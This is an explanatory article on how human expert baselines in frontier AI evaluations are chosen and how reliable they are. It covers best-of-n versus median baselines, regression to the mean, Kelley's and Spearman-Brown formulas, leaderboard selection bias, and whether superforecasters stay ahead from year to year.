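# Human expert baselines in frontier AI evaluations: how to choose them and whether they hold up

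## What is a human expert baseline?

A human expert baseline is the score that a specified group of human experts gets on a test, which evaluators compare with an AI system's score. A score of 70% on an organic chemistry test means little to most readers until they know what a working chemist would get. AI developers and outside evaluators therefore test people as well as models, and report whether a system scores below the experts, matches them or beats them.

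Such a report leaves much open, as a claim from October 2026 shows. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine learning experiments and learn from the results. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the paper's expert baseline by a factor of 2.3. The factor compares the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the experts need 20 hours on a chip and the model needs 10, the model gets a 2.

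To judge that result, a reader has to know which people the model beat, how many there were, how the researchers picked them, and what tasks, tools, time and pay they were given. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 people who had done research in the area of the task they were given. The group's recent employers included OpenAI, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks. Humans and models had 40 hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip, a five-day time limit, and the same AI coding agent to carry out the experiments they described. The humans could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They earned about $119 an hour, got 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field, and worked a median of 67 hours.

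Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline, but averaged the model's six runs per task. Averaging the human attempts would have given a lower baseline. Opus 5.5 refused one task, and its factor on the remaining seven is 2.25.

### Different lines from the same people

Suppose ten experts take a test marked out of 100 and score 41, 48, 52, 55, 58, 62, 64, 67, 73 and 90. An AI system scores 70. These numbers and the last row of the table are invented.

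| Baseline | Score to beat | AI system at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 61 | Above |
| Median expert | 60 | Above |
| Best of two experts drawn at random | 69 on average | Above |
| Lowest score in the top fifth (a chosen percentile) | 73 | Below |
| Best of three experts drawn at random | 74 on average | Below |
| Best of all ten | 90 | Below |
| Average of a representative sample of adults | 35 | Above |

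A company could correctly announce that its system beats the average expert, and a critic could correctly reply that it loses to the best one by 20 points. Best-of-n baselines, which take the highest score among n human attempts, also depend on the number of attempts. In the table, going from two experts to three turns the system's win into a loss, even though no expert has improved at the test. TasteVal has 24 human runs, an average of three per task.

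A best-of-n baseline also depends heavily on one person. Without the top scorer, the best score in the example drops from 90 to 73, while the average drops only from 61 to 58.

Forecasting researchers often use a different baseline, the median of a group's answers. They take the middle answer to each question and score those answers as if one person had given them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

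Suppose three forecasters judge the same three events, all of which happen. The first gives them probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, the second 70%, 20% and 90%, and the third 20%, 90% and 70%. Each forecaster gets a Brier score of about 0.25, roughly the same as answering 50% every time. But the median forecast for each event is 70%, which gets a better score of 0.09. A system that scored 0.15 would therefore beat each forecaster but not the group's median.

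Pooling goes further in the human score of 100% reported for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. According to the LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the score means that at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, solved at least part of each task. The post's author knows of no human who has scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems. Individual human attempts on ARC-AGI-2 succeed 62% of the time, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a survey of AI results against human baselines by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026).

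### Specialists or a cross-section of adults

Most evaluators who want an expert baseline recruit specialists. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, used a group of people, 74.4% of whom held doctorates, and matched each person to questions in their field.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a much broader baseline, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high school diploma. The paper aims to measure how close AI systems come to the whole range of human thinking, which it divides into ten faculties such as memory, attention and social cognition. The people in the sample would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The resulting profile would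 give the system's percentile within the human sample for each faculty.

They call beating the best person in the sample a somewhat stronger test, but they don't require it, because it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum. So far this is a plan, and the paper's example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the plan in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and also opened a $200,000 contest to get some of the tests built.

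*A Definition of AGI* instead uses the proficiency of a well-educated adult as its reference. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that "human level" often means whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They propose anchoring scores to the world population, so that an item's difficulty level corresponds to the share of all people who could solve it. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world population, so they use language models to estimate that share from existing test results. When they checked this method on groups with known scores, the estimates were fairly accurate.

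A cross-section of adults is a sensible baseline for a claim about general intelligence, but not for one about specialist knowledge. Most of those adults would be guessing on a hard virology exam, so a system could outscore nearly all of them without being useful to a virologist.

### What depends on the line

Some safety decisions depend on human expert baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that evaluators often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for high competence in a model. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI both class a system able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high risk. If the experts in such a test are weak or badly matched to the tasks, a developer may judge a model dangerous too early. If the baseline is the best score among many attempts, the developer may do so too late. Outsiders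 can't always tell which has happened, because developers report the details unevenly, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found for three reports from spring 2025.

Claims of human-level or superhuman performance also depend on which people the model is compared with. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model was "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. The humans in that comparison were members of the public. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it tested 458 people in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions and paid them about $130 each, plus $5 per game solved.

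The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses the median player on each level as its human baseline, counting only players who completed that level. Two of the 14 people who tried one of the public games finished it, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two. This standard is stricter than "median human" suggests, but it is still not an expert baseline.

Forecasts of AI progress also use human baselines. On TasteVal, the best models' factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn fed that pace into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superhuman AI across the board moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The forecast depends on the growth rate, and a different human baseline would mostly shift the date when models cross it. If the experts had been twice as efficient,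 models would have crossed the baseline about three months later. At the earlier pace of one doubling every 14 months, the delay would have been more than a year.

### Skill, luck and margins of error

A test score reflects both skill and luck. A person's true score is the average they would get over infinitely many comparable tests. An expert with a true score of 60 might get 68 on one test through luck, such as a familiar question or a correct guess.

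Chance affects experimental results as well as exam scores. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 of their study's experiments nine times each, with new random seeds, to measure how much the results varied by chance. The researchers who produced the study's strongest human runs also measured the spread between identical runs in their first experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that spread.

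The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. It is roughly the typical distance from the average, and for the ten invented experts it is about 14 points. To calculate it, we square each expert's gap from the average of 61 and add up the squares, which gives 1,726. Dividing that by nine, one less than the number of experts, gives the variance, about 192, and the standard deviation is its square root. The variance is useful because the variances of skill and luck can be added together.

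Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that comes from differences in true score rather than luck. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one person's scores on different versions of the test have a standard deviation of 8, so luck has a variance of 64. If that is a third of the total variance, the reliability is about 0.67. If the reliability were 0, the ranking of the experts would be random. The top scorer's expected lead on a second test is usually smaller than on the first, and the lower the reliability, the smaller it is.

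A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times, 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. With only ten experts, the interval for the average of 61 runs from about 51 to 71, which includes the AI system's 70. So even the claim that the system beats the average expert is less certain than it appeared from the table. The result should be called parity, which means that the data don't show a clear difference between the system and the baseline, but don't prove that they are equal either.

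In TasteVal, a factor of 1 means parity. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, entirely above 1. GPT-6 Astra had a factor of 1.60, but its interval of 0.77 to 3.02 includes 1, so its result is consistent with parity.

ARC Prize first used the second-best human player as the baseline for each level, but luck could affect that player's result. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, however well a person played afterward, so the second-best run might have depended on a good guess. The foundation switched to the median player and also loosened a cap on scores, and together the changes raised results by about half a percentage point. Where the baseline was set mattered little then, because every frontier model in *ARC-AGI-3* scored below 1%, and it matters most when a system scores close to the baseline.

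### Two questions to keep apart

One question about any expert baseline is whether the experts outperform others and would do so again on new tasks. If evaluators pick the top scorers from a set of results and then report those same results as the experts' level, luck inflates the baseline. To avoid this, evaluators can use one set of results to pick the experts (the selection data) and a separate set to measure how well they do (the scoring data). A best-of-n baseline uses the same results for both. In TasteVal this favors the humans, so on this count the lead of Opus 5.5 may be understated.

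The comparison with the AI system can also be unfair, even when the experts' skill is beyond doubt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model. Its best score was 62.7% with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, but it reached 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between turns. The human baseline was the same in both cases, and human players remember their earlier reasoning without special software.

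How a model compares with human experts can also depend on how much money each side spends. An average TasteVal attempt cost $9,123 for a human and $282 for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn gave both sides equal computing time, but they suggest the model might have done much better with an equal budget.

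## Why do top scorers usually do worse the next time?

People who come top of a test have usually been lucky as well as skilled, and the luck rarely repeats. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) shows this in baseball. It compares 18 major league players' batting averages, the share of at bats that end in a hit, over their first 45 at bats of the 1970 season and over the rest of the season. The top six fell from .348 to .281, and the bottom three rose from .178 to .267. The average of all 18 stayed at .265, so hitting hadn't become harder in general.

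Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the group's average when they take another test. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, warn that it is easy to mistake for the effect of a treatment. If a coach had given those bottom three players extra lessons in May, the lessons would have seemed very effective. Barnett and colleagues (2005), in another paper called *Regression to the mean*, add that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is large, and when researchers retest only the people they selected by their first scores, as when an evaluator picks the best experts from one test and follows up only with them.

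### How much of a lead survives

The standard theory of test scores starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

Error here means luck, good or bad. It averages zero over many tests and has nothing to do with a person's true score.

In a large group that averages 61, some of the people who score 80 have a true score of 75 and gained five points by luck, while others have a true score of 85 and lost five. True scores of 75 are more common than true scores of 85 because they are closer to the average. So most of the people who scored 80 were lucky, and as a group they will average below 80 on the next test.

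To find out how far below, we can draw the straight line that best predicts second scores from first scores. Its slope is the covariance of the two scores (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the first. Luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other, so the two scores vary together only through the true scores, and their covariance equals the variance of the true scores. The slope is therefore the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores, which is the reliability. The result is Kelley's formula, which Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, traces to a 1947 statistics textbook:

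expected true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

The ten invented experts in the previous section averaged 61 on a test with a reliability of 0.67. The top scorer got 90, so the formula gives an expected score on a fresh test of 61 + 0.67 × 29, or about 80. For the lowest scorer, who got 41, it gives about 48. The second-best expert scored 73 to the AI system's 70, but has an expected score of 69 on a fresh test. If the system's true score is 70, its expected score is one point higher than that expert's.

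Pulling scores toward the average like this is called shrinkage. *The Geometry of Informativeness (2026)*, a paper on multi-site trials, shows that the right amount of shrinkage for a site's result depends in the same way on the result's reliability. Efron and Morris calculated the shrinkage for their baseball players from the first 45 at bats alone and got a factor of 0.21, which meant the leaders should keep about a fifth of their early lead. The top six kept 19% of it. For 15 of the 18 players, the shrunken estimate was closer than the early average to their batting average for the rest of the season, and shrinkage cut the total squared error by 71%.

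### The top 2%, tested again

Suppose evaluators test a large group whose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and keep the top 2%. The same cutoff originally defined superforecasters, the most accurate people in a large forecasting tournament.

People in the top 2% score at least 2.05 standard deviations above the average. To get their average score, we divide the height of the standard bell curve at that cutoff, 0.0484, by the share of people above it, 0.02, which gives 2.42 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying this by the test's reliability gives their expected average on a fresh test.

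| Reliability | Expected average on a fresh test (standard deviations above the group) | Percentile of that score | Share who make the top 2% again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 99th | 100% |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 97th | 36% |
| 0.65 | 1.6 | 94th | 27% |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 83rd | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 50th | 2% |

Top scorers' lead shrinks the next time, but it disappears only if the reliability is zero. Even at a reliability of 0.40, they are six times as likely as someone else picked at random to score in the top 2% on the retest. At 0.65, nearly three in four of them should drop out of the top 2%, so turnover at the top doesn't show that the original ranking was all luck.

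The opposite mistake matters more for comparisons with AI. If evaluators report 2.42 as their experts' level and the reliability is 0.65, they overstate that level by about 0.85 standard deviations. An AI system with a true score of 2.0 would score below the reported figure but above the same experts on a fresh test.

### Where Kelley's formula goes wrong

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, which holds when true scores and luck both follow normal distributions. But a group may contain a few people who are far better than a normal distribution would predict. Efron and Morris deliberately included one, Roberto Clemente, whose record in other years already marked him as an exceptional hitter. He started at .400. The shrinkage estimate for him was .290, but he went on to hit .346, the best of the 18 players.

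Clemente's case also raises the question of which average to shrink toward. Brennan points out that a person has a separate estimate for each subgroup they belong to. If the expert who scored 90 belongs to a group of specialists who average 80, and the reliability is the same, the formula gives an estimate of about 87 instead of 80. Both estimates are calculated correctly, so the choice depends on whether the evaluator had good reason, before seeing the scores, to think of this person as a specialist.

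Luck may also affect some people's scores more than others'. Efron and Morris found this kind of difference in infection rates for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate was 29% above what its age mix would predict, but that figure had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The second city was 21% above, with a standard deviation of only 4 points. Shrinkage reduced the first city's excess to 3.5% and the second's only to 19%. An expert who tops a ranking after ten questions can likewise fall behind a rival who has answered two hundred. When luck affects everyone's scores equally, shrinkage toward a common average leaves the order unchanged.

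People may also really improve or decline between tests. If everyone gains five points from practice, a top scorer who would otherwise have dropped five will get the same score again. Retesting only the top scorers can't separate the two effects, but retesting the whole group helps, as the unchanged .265 did for the baseball players.

Forecasting adds a complication because forecasters often choose which questions to answer and when. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that average accuracy rose steadily as the date of the outcome approached. Someone who habitually forecasts late will therefore score well year after year, and a simple calculation will count that habit as skill. Himmelstein and colleagues adjusted for the timing of forecasts and the difficulty of questions, and their results suggest that this identifies skilled forecasters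 better than simpler scoring.

### What a longer test buys

A longer test gives good and bad luck more chances to cancel out. If a test becomes n times as long, each person's true total becomes n times as large, and the variance of those totals grows by a factor of n squared. The luck on each part is independent of the rest, so its variance grows only by a factor of n. Putting both into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

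new reliability = n × old reliability ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × old reliability)

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.40 raises its reliability to 0.57. Making it four times as long raises it to 0.73, and ten times as long to 0.87. Reaching 0.75 takes 4.5 times as many questions. Halving a test with a reliability of 0.75 lowers its reliability to 0.60.

Textbooks usually derive the Spearman-Brown formula for parts that measure the same thing equally well, which real questions seldom do. Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, proved that the formula still describes how reliability approaches 1 in long tests if the questions are drawn at random from one pool, even one that covers several skills. But the paper's simulations showed that when a short test covers several skills, the formula can overestimate how reliable a longer version will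 be.

An example from Ellis shows how much a test's reliability depends on which questions are drawn. The pool has three kinds of question, with error variances of 3, 6 and 9, and the true-score variance is 1. A three-question test has a reliability of 0.50 if every question has an error variance of 3, and 0.25 if every question has an error variance of 9. Expert baselines often rest on short, mixed tests. TasteVal's eight tasks, for instance, range from choosing training data to making a model resist hostile prompts.

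### The best of several attempts

Evaluators also select for luck when they take the best of several attempts. Suppose two equally skilled people take the same test, so that only luck separates their scores. If the scores are normally distributed, they differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The higher score is, on average, half that gap above the mean, or about 0.56 standard deviations.

With n people, the chance that the best score falls below a given value is the chance that one person's score does, raised to the power of n. This gives the distribution of the best score. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the integral for its average, which a computer can evaluate. If scores are normally distributed, the best score is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three people, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

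Suppose ten experts all have a true score of 60, and luck has a standard deviation of 8, as in the earlier example. The highest score among three of them will average about 67, and the highest among all ten about 72. An AI system that scores 65 is better than all ten experts, yet it would fall below the highest of their scores about 95% of the time.

Experts differ in skill, so part of a top scorer's lead is real, and Kelley's formula can estimate how much. Suppose we draw three experts from a large group with an average score of 61, a standard deviation of 14 and a reliability of 0.67. On average, the best of the three will score about 73 but have a true score of about 69, so luck accounts for about 4 points of their 12-point lead over the group average.

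The human baseline in TasteVal benefits from this kind of luck, since it takes the best attempt on each task. Opus 5.5's score has a smaller upward bias, because it was the best of the 20 models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested. Most of the 20 were older and far behind, so only a few could have taken first place by luck. Jaffe and Sherburn also note that errors are highly correlated across models, since the choice of tasks affects them all. The shared part of the error doesn't help one model overtake another.

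### Luck at the top of AI leaderboards

Selection inflates the top score more when many similar AI systems compete. Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion (2025)* reports that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would average 2.0 standard deviations above their true level.

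*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports results for two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, entered on the leaderboard. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the gap is not surprising. But a developer who published only the higher score would have moved up four places without improving the model.

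In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 entries in their snapshot tied for first place at 79.2%. They estimated that this score was inflated by 0.9 percentage points. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this inflation. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

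Luck inflates top scores more on short benchmarks. The largest correction among the 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* was 3.86 points, for an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. If a company says its best model beat the human experts by two points on a test of that size, the lead may be mostly luck.

### Which side each bias favors

| What evaluators do | What happens | Side it favors |
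|---|---|---|
| Score experts on the same results they used to pick them | The human score is too high | Humans |
| Pick experts by credentials | The bar may be lower than the word "expert" suggests | AI |
| Give experts little reason to try hard | The human score is too low | AI |
| Compare the best of n humans with an average AI run | The human score is too high for a typical expert | Humans |
| Compare the best of many AI systems with one human group | The AI score is too high | AI |
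| Keep only questions that experts got right | The human score is too high | Humans |
| Keep only questions that people got wrong | The human score is too low | AI |
| Keep only questions that AI models got wrong | The score is too low for those models, and probably for similar ones | Humans |

Experts picked by degree have no inflated result to fall back from, because a degree is not a score on the test. Test theory assumes that luck averages zero in any subgroup, but Brennan notes that this holds only if nobody chose the subgroup by its observed scores. Experts picked by degree may still be less skilled than readers imagine. In *SciPredict*, the highest qualification was a master's degree for 17.9% of the human group and a bachelor's for 7.7%. That may be a good group, but readers need to know who was in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications,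 how they were recruited, and anything about the recruitment that was likely to bias the sample.

Filtering questions has much the same effect as picking top scorers. Some science benchmarks filter their questions by whether experts or non-experts could answer them. If a question stays in the test because an expert guessed the answer correctly, the guess counts as knowledge, and other experts will do worse on that question.

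Several of these biases can affect the same comparison, and they may not cancel out. For example, a developer might compare the best of its ten models with the best of three people. To tell which side's score was raised more by luck, a reader would need to know the spread of scores on each side as well as how many models and people were tested.

### What a fresh test can fix

Psychologists worked out the remedy decades ago, when they were combining test scores to choose people for jobs and schools. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a 1950 symposium, where Charles Mosier argued that anyone who sets a formula's weights on one sample must test it on a separate one. Mosier also suggested splitting a sample in two and using each half to check the other, so that no data is wasted.

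The same method works for experts. Evaluators can pick the top scorers on the odd-numbered questions and report their scores on the even-numbered ones, then swap the halves and average the two results. Each round keeps the selection data separate from the scoring data. Because each half is a shorter test, it selects less reliably, and the people it picks will on average be slightly weaker than those the full test would have found.

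Xu and colleagues used such a split to estimate how much AI leaderboards overstate the top model's score. They ranked the models on a random half of the tasks, rescored the top model on the other half, and repeated this 200 times for each benchmark. The gap between the top model's two scores averaged 2.38 percentage points across the 14 benchmarks. The gap would be about 1.4 times smaller on a full leaderboard because it has twice as many tasks.

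When there is no fresh test, a statistical correction can partly remove the inflation in the top score. Xu and colleagues drew many random samples of tasks, found the winner in each, and measured how far its score in the sample exceeded its score on the whole set. They scaled this excess for sample size and subtracted it from the leader's score. In the split test, this cut the average gap from 2.38 points to 0.73. The correction can subtract too much, particularly when real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

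Top scorers' results on a fresh test are free of selection bias but still noisy. If luck shifts scores with a standard deviation of 8 points, one expert's score on the fresh test will fall within about 16 points of their true score 95% of the time. The average of ten experts' scores will fall within about 5 points of their average true score equally often. Halving either margin would take four times as many questions.

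A fresh test also doesn't help with experts who weren't trying or who came from the wrong field, because they will score low again unless the pay and recruitment change. If a developer picked its AI system as the best of many, the system needs a fresh test as much as the humans do, preferably on the same new questions.

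## Do superforecasters stay ahead from year to year?

Each season of a forecasting tournament is a fresh test, because the questions are about events that haven't happened yet. Most of the evidence on whether good forecasters stay good comes from the Good Judgment Project. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which won a 2011–2015 tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

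*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two seasons. The project started with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose or leave office in Italy before 2012, and could update each forecast until its question closed, about 100 days later on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training, or to trade in a prediction market. Everyone who answered enough questions got $150 for the first season, however accurate they were.

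*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports four seasons of about nine months each, with 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions. After each season, the project invited the top 2% of each experimental group to become superforecasters. The first class had 60 members, five from each of 12 groups, which is closer to 2.7% of the people who started. They went into five elite teams of 12.

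*Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander's essay on Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, points out that the top 2% is a cutoff, not a natural group. The best forecaster who missed the cut was probably about as good as the lowest-ranked one who made it.

### What happened to the first 60

In their second year, the superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. The project used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On yes-or-no questions, this gives twice the score of the version described earlier, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. For forecasts made in a question's first week, superforecasters averaged 0.25, trained people on ordinary teams 0.40, and untrained people working alone 0.46. In the last week, the averages were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26.

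Mellers and colleagues found "no evidence" that the superforecasters had regressed to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 paper from the same project, reports that they did not regress as expected two years in a row.

That is less remarkable given how much their working conditions had changed. The project had given them a flattering title and put them in teams with other top scorers. They made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 on ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions instead of 61. Mellers and colleagues compare the elite teams to a "steroid injection".

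Top scorers' second-year scores reflect the net effect of regression to the mean, which lowers them, and better conditions, which raise them. If the correlation between one year's scores and the next is 0.65, the top 2% should fall by about 0.85 standard deviations, as calculated earlier. If elite teams and extra effort raised their scores by the same amount, the superforecasters would appear not to have regressed at all. With a correlation of 0.40, the gain would have to be about 1.45 standard deviations to offset the regression.

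The project could have separated the two effects by leaving a random half of the top scorers in their old groups. Instead, it invited them all, which made sense because it was trying to win a tournament.

Atanasov and colleagues found that in the third season, superforecasters in their second year on elite teams scored better than newcomers who had qualified working alone, averaging about 0.171 compared with 0.196. Both groups had qualified on a single season's results, so luck should have improved their qualifying scores about equally. The gap suggests that a year on an elite team made people better, though the least committed members of the first class had probably left by then, which could also explain part of the gap.

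In the fourth season, 122 superforecasters traded individually in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. Of these, 100 had come straight from ordinary groups and had never been on an elite team. The superforecasters' market scored 0.173 on 136 new questions, against 0.215 for a market of 404 ordinary forecasters. This is better evidence that the project had found real skill, because the 20% lead didn't depend on teamwork. But the superforecasters had more practice, since 62% of that season's ordinary forecasters were new to the project. The evidence as a whole fits the 2015 paper's conclusion that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

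### How stable is forecasting accuracy?

Scores from forecasters whose conditions stayed the same are a better guide to how much of a lead should last. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports most of the published figures. The exception is 0.65, which *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) takes from Tetlock and Gardner's book.

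| Correlation | What it compares | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Accuracy on two random halves of the questions | 515 in the Good Judgment Project |
| 0.65 | Accuracy in one year and the next | All forecasters in the project |
| 0.37 and 0.44 | Leaderboard rank in one season and the next | 412 and 244 ordinary forecasters in the project |
| 0.25 and 0.18 | Rank by prediction-market earnings in one season and the next | 237 and 508 ordinary traders in the project |
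| 0.36 | Accuracy on two sets of questions in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, first season | 326 people recruited openly online |
| 0.54 | The same, second season | 547 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk |

The 0.75 correlation is the highest figure even though it comes from short tests. People answered 43 questions on average, so each half had only about 21. The project's forecasters answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, and longer tests should give a higher correlation. So something other than test length must lower the correlation between seasons. Kokotajlo suggests that volunteers had children, changed jobs or stopped reading the news for a while. Luck may also have raised the 0.75. An unexpected event, such as the fall of a government, can affect questions in both halves, and a forecaster who happened to predict it will look skilled in both.

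The gap between 0.65 and the leaderboard figures of 0.37 and 0.44 is harder to explain. Atanasov and colleagues left out everyone who became a superforecaster, which lowers the correlation, but if scores are normally distributed, removing the top 2% reduces it only from 0.65 to about 0.63. Using ranks instead of scores reduces it to about 0.61.

The comparison groups probably matter more. Atanasov and colleagues ranked people within their own experimental group. If the book's figure pools all the groups, then in both years someone on a trained team will tend to beat someone working alone without training, and their different conditions will look like a difference in skill. Moving the top scorers to elite teams would also raise a pooled correlation, because it helped people who had already done well. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Kokotajlo doesn't explain how the book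 calculated its figure.

The figures of 0.37 and 0.44 are the closest match for an evaluator who wants to know how this year's top scorers will do next year under the same conditions. They imply that the top 2% will score about one standard deviation above the average next year. However, they don't measure accuracy alone, because anyone who skipped a question received the group's average score for it, which pulled less active people toward the middle of the leaderboard.

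Market earnings are less stable than Brier scores because one large bet can largely determine a trader's earnings for the season, while the Brier score on one question can't be worse than 2. If so, top traders should fall back further than other top scorers after joining the elite teams. They averaged within 0.005 of the newcomers who had qualified by stating probabilities on their own. But there were only 21 traders, and the margin of error was about 0.018 each way, so the data don't rule out a sizable difference.

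The Hybrid Forecasting Competition was a later IARPA tournament with seasons of six to eight months. Himmelstein and colleagues explain that it assigned forecasters to research teams at random, so no team could get ahead by recruiting better people. One possible reason reliability rose from 0.36 to 0.54 is that the paid workers in the second season varied more in skill or effort than the first season's recruits. Reliability rises when people differ more, even if the amount of luck stays the same.

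A test's reliability depends on who takes it, and it is lower among superforecasters because they are more alike in skill. If a test has a reliability of 0.65 for a large group, the reliability will be only about 0.44 when just the top 2% take another test of the same length. One season's results are therefore a fairly good way to identify superforecasters, but a poor way to tell which of them is best.

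### Did 70% keep their status?

About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to the book. Kokotajlo's post repeats this figure, as does a summary page of the same title by AI Impacts, the research group that published the post. *Book Review* cites the figure, along with the 0.65 correlation, as evidence that superforecasters weren't just lucky.

Kokotajlo takes keeping superforecaster status to mean staying in the top 2%. But with a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would stay there. For 70% to stay, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, far above any figure in the table.

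The project's rules suggest that the 70% instead measures how many superforecasters stayed in the project, not how well they did. Atanasov and colleagues write that superforecasters kept their status unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary forecasters, so someone who had a mediocre year was still a superforecaster the next.

The numbers don't quite fit that reading either. Of the 60 people on elite teams in the second season, 49 (82%) were on elite teams in the third. Of the 126 on elite teams in the third season, 107 (85%) continued as superforecasters in the fourth.

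The book may instead have counted superforecasters whose new scores, earned on elite teams, would have put them in the top 2% of ordinary forecasters. A correlation of 0.65 would produce a figure of 70% if the elite teams raised scores by about 0.9 standard deviations, close to the 0.85 needed to hide regression to the mean in the superforecasters' average. So the 0.65, the 70% and the apparent lack of regression could all be correct, because better conditions would have offset the drop in scores from having less luck.

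On any of these readings, the 70% doesn't come from a retest under equal conditions, so an evaluator who picks ten top scorers shouldn't expect seven of them to be top scorers again. Even a return rate of 27% would be evidence of skill, since it would be more than 13 times what luck alone would produce.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

Evaluators often want to ask superforecasters about subjects other than the ones that earned them the title. Within world politics, skill seems to carry over well from one kind of question to another. In an analysis quoted by AI Impacts, the project's researchers sorted questions by region, length and answer format and found that people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of the project's forecasters over two years and called their skills "surprisingly consistent over time".

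Beating specialists on their own subjects is a harder test for superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a 2022 tournament about long-term risks such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The 169 participants included superforecasters and domain experts. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were substantially more accurate than educated members of the public.

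The generalists matched the specialists, which is impressive, but they did not outperform them. There were only 38 questions, and some were probably driven by the same trends, so either group could be somewhat better than the other without the data showing it. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed those errors.

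Davies and Ferris ran two small forecasting tournaments about COVID-19 in 2020 for doctors and others training in public health in England. Seventeen people answered nine questions in the first, and nine of them came back to answer eight in the second. Their paper, *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* (2022), reports "minimal correlation" between the two rounds.

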